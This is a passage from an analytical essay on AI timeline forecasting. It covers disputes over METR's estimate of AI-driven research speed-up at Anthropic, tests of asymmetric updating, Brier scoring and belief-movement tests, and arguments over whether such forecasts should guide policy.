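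OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The headcount answer implies that frontier AI is equivalent to a 1.67-fold increase in staff (1/0.6), and the square root of 1.67 is about 1.3.

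| Acceleration of each researcher | Headcount a team would give up | Experimental compute it would give up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 98% | 91% | About 1.6 |
| 1.3-fold, from OpenAI's survey | 40% | 30% | 1.10 to 1.12 |

Asking people what they would give up works better than asking them to name a multiple, because it makes them consider what the team would lose. Tadepalli gave his own experience as a warning about multiples. He had written his review of METR's report in eight hours, and thought it would have taken a working week without AI. If asked about his productivity that day, he might have said "five times", though this was one burst of work that suited AI. He also suspected that fewer people would claim to be 1,100 per cent more productive than would claim to be 12 times as productive, although the two are the same.

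The comparison still has weaknesses. OpenAI asked about the advantage over GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. The researchers also worked at a different company with different models. Tadepalli expected the true uplift to be a little higher than the survey implied.

Tadepalli's alternative causes also don't fully account for METR's main estimate of 1.9. Multiplying 1.24 for experimental compute by 1.12 for AI's help gives 1.39. Something else would have to speed up progress by a further factor of 1.37, and he doesn't say what. Hiring might supply some of it. But 1.39 is almost the same as the figure METR found when it included models from all developers. Anyone persuaded by his numbers therefore has reason to doubt the 1.9 as well as the 80 per cent.

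Google DeepMind's recovery gave Tadepalli another reason for doubt. He had written the company off because he believed OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to stay ahead. Then two new DeepMind models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, did very well on benchmarks, while DeepMind's results on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI assistance already decided who led the field, a company with weaker assistance should not have caught up. But Tadepalli was comparing public models, while METR's estimate relied on unreleased ones, and he accepted that DeepMind was probably still behind internally. The recovery is decent evidence that no company has yet gained a lead that others can't close, but weak evidence about how much AI speeds up Anthropic.

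### Who should have been surprised

Tadepalli called the updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and mentioned people who posted that METR's results had made them feel physically ill. This charge is testable, because a forecaster's probability before a report should equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after it, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose somebody gives SAR in 2027 a 30 per cent chance, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that METR will find a doubling, which would raise their forecast to 60 per cent. Any other result should then lower it to 20 per cent, since 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 is 30. Someone who would have stayed at 30 per cent after a report of no acceleration has updated asymmetrically, and will drift towards early dates whatever METR finds.

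Zvi also criticised the size of the reaction, but because he thought people should have updated earlier. He updated only slightly himself, because staff at the AI companies had been saying for some time that what they saw inside meant short timelines. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He thought a large update in November was probably wise, but showed that the forecaster had made a mistake earlier.

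The published figures partly support him. Anthropic had reported at least 1.5 and then 1.7, so METR's 1.9 was a modest increase. The AI Futures Project had last updated its forecast in August, before either document, so in November it had to account for three months of news at once. However, a company preparing to go public has reasons to make its technology look powerful. An outside team that has access to the internal data and is free to reach its own conclusions provides independent evidence that the company's own statements can't, even when the number barely changes. METR also estimated AI's share, which the AI Futures Project needed for its calculation.

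McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Publishing figures for experimental compute would do much to settle Tadepalli's objection about rival causes. But it would also show competitors part of what was driving the speed-up, which was McCandlish's reason for the redactions in METR's report.

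## What the cases have in common, and what can be scored

The eight disputes concern different milestones, but every event that has resolved so far falls well short of superintelligence.

| Case | Milestone | Source of the number | Kind of objection | What has resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala's study, 2012 | Human-level AI, variously defined | One year taken from each published statement | Data, definition | 15 dates had passed by 2012, all without human-level AI |
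| Biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | A model of training computation, weighted by judgement | Model | Some inputs: algorithms improved much faster than assumed |
| Deference to Yudkowsky, 2022 | Extinction from AI, and earlier dates for AI and nanotechnology | Judgement | Record, motive | Two old forecasts, both wrong |
| Public bets, 2022 | An Olympiad gold medal, benchmark scores | Judgement, stated as odds | Definition | Both, for the side that expected faster progress |
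| AI 2027 timelines model, 2025 | Superhuman coder | A simulation with mostly judged inputs | Model, data | Only the first few doublings of the time horizon |
| AI 2027 authors' revisions, 2025–26 | Automated coder, TED-AI | New models and judgement | Record, definition | Predictions for 2025, at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace |
| Panels and surveys, 2016–26 | AGI, machines that can do every task | Combined answers | Record, definition | Benchmarks and the gold medal, mostly sooner than forecast |
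| November 2026 shift | SAR, TED-AI before 2028 | METR's estimate, put through several models | Data, model | Nothing |

Critics changed a published result when they could point to a particular error. Grace found that a column had been misread, and correcting it removed the finding that experts did no better than anyone else. An odd result that titotal noticed came from a bug, and fixing it moved a median by nine months. Yudkowsky, arguing against biological anchors, and Garfinkel, arguing against Yudkowsky, gave readers reasons to trust a number less but didn't offer a better one. Tadepalli did offer an alternative number. Anyone who accepts that AI speeds up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.12 can use that figure in place of the AI Futures Project's 1.7, although it comes from a survey at a different company.

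Forecasters often keep the structure of the work they criticise, as Kokotajlo did with Cotra's model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), his group builds models partly because it found nothing close to a consensus among experts and thought most of them had given AGI forecasting little thought.

Corrections don't always reach later readers. In their 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues still quote the finding that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts, ten years after Grace showed where it came from. They also write that Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030, and cite the post in which he and his colleagues explain that his median at publication was 2028. (Language models did most of the drafting for the review, and human researchers checked it.)

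### Scoring a single forecast

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a probability. It equals (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave the actual outcome by the probability the other gave it.

Suppose one forecaster gives SAR before 2029 a 50 per cent chance, as Kokotajlo did in August 2026, and another gives it 20 per cent.

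| Outcome | Brier score at 50% | Brier score at 20% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR before 2029 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.5 to 1 for the first forecaster |
| No SAR before 2029 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.6 to 1 for the second |

A reader who had trusted the two forecasters equally should put the probability that the first is better at about 71 per cent if SAR arrives, and the probability that the second is better at about 62 per cent if it does not. Either way, there is still a substantial chance that the forecaster who got this result wrong is the better one.

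The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Somebody who believes p but states q expects a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for misstating one's belief. A forecaster who believes 50 per cent but says 20 to seem more cautious expects a score of 0.34 instead of 0.25.

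More questions would separate the two forecasters better. If one kept giving events a 50 per cent chance and the other 20 per cent, and one of them was always right about the chances, the evidence would on average reach 20 to 1 in that forecaster's favour after about 13 to 16 events. This assumes the events are unrelated, which is seldom true of AI questions.

Seeing whether a forecast event happens by a deadline provides some evidence too, but very little at first. Kokotajlo gave an automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by January 2027. If none arrives by then, the likelihood ratio in favour of somebody who had given it 2 per cent is only 0.98/0.90, or 1.09 to 1.

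### Testing revisions before the event

Readers can also check whether a forecaster's revisions are consistent with one another long before they know whether the forecast was right. Tadepalli's charge of asymmetric updating relies on one such check, the rule that the average expected change must be zero. Joe Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that a rational forecaster can still predict the direction of the next revision. Someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper should expect to become more confident, but the 1 per cent chance of a fall to zero balances the 99 per cent chance of a small rise.

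Under the same rule, nobody should see more than a 50 per cent chance that their probability will double, or more than a one-in-x chance that it will grow x-fold. Somebody who gives SAR before 2029 a 20 per cent chance should think it at most one-third likely that they will ever reach 60 per cent. Carlsmith applies the rule to his own earlier estimates, which were a 5 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then. Together they implied that he would put the risk at only about 8 per cent once such AI existed. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5 per cent estimate.

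A forecaster can also become steadily more worried without making a mistake. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to Katja Grace. A boat is on a river with an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten would be deadly, so the risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign further down will say so. The passengers should expect to find no sign, which would raise the risk to 10 per cent. The risk would then fall to zero if the waterfall turned out to be small. Similarly, somebody who expects SAR in 2027 but doubts that TED-AI would follow by the end of that year should expect their probability for TED-AI to rise when SAR arrives, and then probably to fall as the year runs out.

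Kokotajlo's remark in January 2026 that he expected to shorten his timelines was therefore consistent if he also saw a smaller chance of a larger move toward longer ones. Carlsmith adds that people should not stay close to an old number just to look consistent, because the old number may have been wrong.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They add up the squares of all the changes in a probability and call the total its movement. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which also appears in the expected Brier score. If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

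A forecaster who goes from 50 per cent to 20 and back to 50 has a movement of 0.18, because each change contributes 0.3², or 0.09. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and then returns to 0.25, so it has not fallen overall. This suggests overreaction, but one path can't prove it. Augenblick and Rabin describe a perfectly rational person who starts at 50 per cent and receives two clues, each of which is right three times out of four. In three cases out of eight, the clues conflict and the person returns to 50 per cent after a movement of 0.125. In the other five, the clues agree, and uncertainty falls by 0.16 with a movement of only 0.085. Over all eight cases, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

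A single forecaster's probabilities have to move a lot before a reader can show overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if somebody starts at 50 per cent and updates correctly, their total movement has less than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding about 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the true limit is closer to 1.31. Even at the lower limit, a forecaster would have to make 15 moves between 50 and 20 per cent before a reader could reject correct updating, which would take nearly four years with quarterly revisions.

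The test works better on many questions together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made between 2011 and 2014 about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question also tended to do so on others. If the same is true of AI forecasters, a reader could use short-range forecasts to identify who overreacts, and give less weight to those people's revisions of their long-range forecasts.

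Greenblatt's forecasts of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 are a short, real path. He cut his probability from about 25 per cent to about 15 in August 2025, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* records a later rise to a bit below 30 per cent for the same deadline. Counting that as 30, the movement is 0.0325, while uncertainty has risen by 0.0225. The pattern matches the 50–20–50 example, but there is far too little movement to conclude anything. The post also calls its guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", so some of the change may have come from rethinking rather than new evidence. Random error in the stated numbers also adds to movement, and an error of about five percentage points each time would add 0.005 per revision.

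Most timeline forecasters publish a median date, which this test can't use. Augenblick and Rabin show that wild swings in an expected value can be likely for a rational person, so we can't judge the swings without knowing how uncertain that person was. A median date also moves later just because time passes. A reader of the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues asked them to show how their whole probability distributions had changed over time. From those distributions, anyone could read off the probability of AGI by a fixed year at each revision and run the test.

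*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If this applies to AI timelines, forecasters might overreact to each new benchmark score but underreact to a report like METR's. Zvi and Tadepalli, who criticised the November revisions from opposite sides, could then both be right about some of the people they had in mind.

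### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on forecasts of human extinction from AI, which are closely related to forecasts of superintelligence. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement, and they find none of these for extinction from AI.

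They write that we can learn nothing about losing control of superintelligent AI from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, because they are too different. There is also no theory for AI like the one astronomers use to work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. They consider estimates based on the brain's computation, such as Cotra's, far more tenuous. Forecasts based on judgement alone vary enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

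A good record also doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about very small probabilities, because somebody who wildly exaggerates rare dangers could still have an excellent one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a trillion questions under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

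This objection hardly affects timelines, because the disputed probabilities are not tiny. If one forecaster says 20 per cent and another says 50, a dozen or so good questions are enough to show which is more accurate. The lack of similar past events matters more, though how much depends on the milestone. Past forecasts of METR's time horizon are a reasonable guide to who will predict next year's horizon well, but a much weaker guide to who understands the step from automated research to superintelligence.

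Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, as long as the outcome is clear and matters in practice. A Metaculus forecast once put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. The two agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on exams. The AI Futures Project's milestones matter in practice, but their outcomes are unclear. An automated coder would matter a great deal, for example, but it is defined by which a company would choose to keep, its engineers or its AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer its preference.

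In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is rare or unique. According to the EA Forum's automatic summary of the piece, her reasons include that probabilities make it possible to see who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenario planning. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They do say that those who want to restrict people's freedom have the burden of proof, but that concerns who must justify a policy, not what effects it would have.

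The AI Futures Project replied to titotal that people have to decide anyway. This applies to governments too, since doing nothing is also a decision. Suppose that preparing for SAR to arrive before 2029 costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if it did. Preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 10 per cent, so forecasters who put the probability at 20 and 50 per cent would both recommend it. If preparing would prevent only $3 billion of harm, the threshold is about 33 per cent, and only the second forecaster would recommend it.

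Many decisions do not require a precise date. Sarma and colleagues recommend building technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, which would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that work across a range of risk estimates. It is harder to decide on burdensome measures that make sense only on short timelines, such as the industry-wide pause that the AI Futures Project wants. Williams is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, but he knows of no conclusive argument against it and thinks the possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. That is a reason to take a 20 per cent forecast seriously, but it does not provide what Narayanan and Kapoor demand, a justification that the people who bear the burden could accept.

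Acting on a forecast can also make it harder to score. Sarma and colleagues compare AI timelines with Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast of SAR in 2027 could attract investment that brings SAR forward, or it could alarm governments into delaying SAR, and the forecast would then seem too early because people had believed it.

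### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to agree on events that will resolve soon. Sarma and colleagues want regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a public record of who does well. Redwood Research, which put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6 per cent, made a similar request of Anthropic. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished that Anthropic had also predicted what should happen along the way, so that readers could start judging the forecast before its deadline.

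As with Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, an event helps decide between two sides only if they expect different results. Both sides also have to trust the measurement. METR objected to Anthropic's staff survey partly because METR's own research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. An indicator that changes only at full automation could therefore come too late. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, but the companies hold the data needed to tell.

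Conditional questions can show where a disagreement lies. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical evaluation results and asked what would follow. One question was how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI had matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Two people can agree on that probability and still disagree about whether AI will match top researchers by 2027, or the other way round. But, as with forecasts that assume no slowdown, nobody can score the answer if the condition fails.

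Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts conditional on policy, because a government can't tell from a 20 per cent chance of an event whether its actions would change that chance. But conditional forecasts are easy to misread. Governments might agree to a pause only after AI had become very capable. Forecasters could then give superintelligence by 2030 a higher probability with a pause than without one, even if they all think a pause would delay it.

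Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for the event. The theory is that careful people will converge on the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the method did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the 2022 tournament used it for long-range questions. It works if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the right answer and they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. With AI timelines, they often have an easier way, because earlier medians are public. Somebody who expects AGI in 2032 but knows that the last panel's median was 2050 could expect the best score by answering close to 2050.
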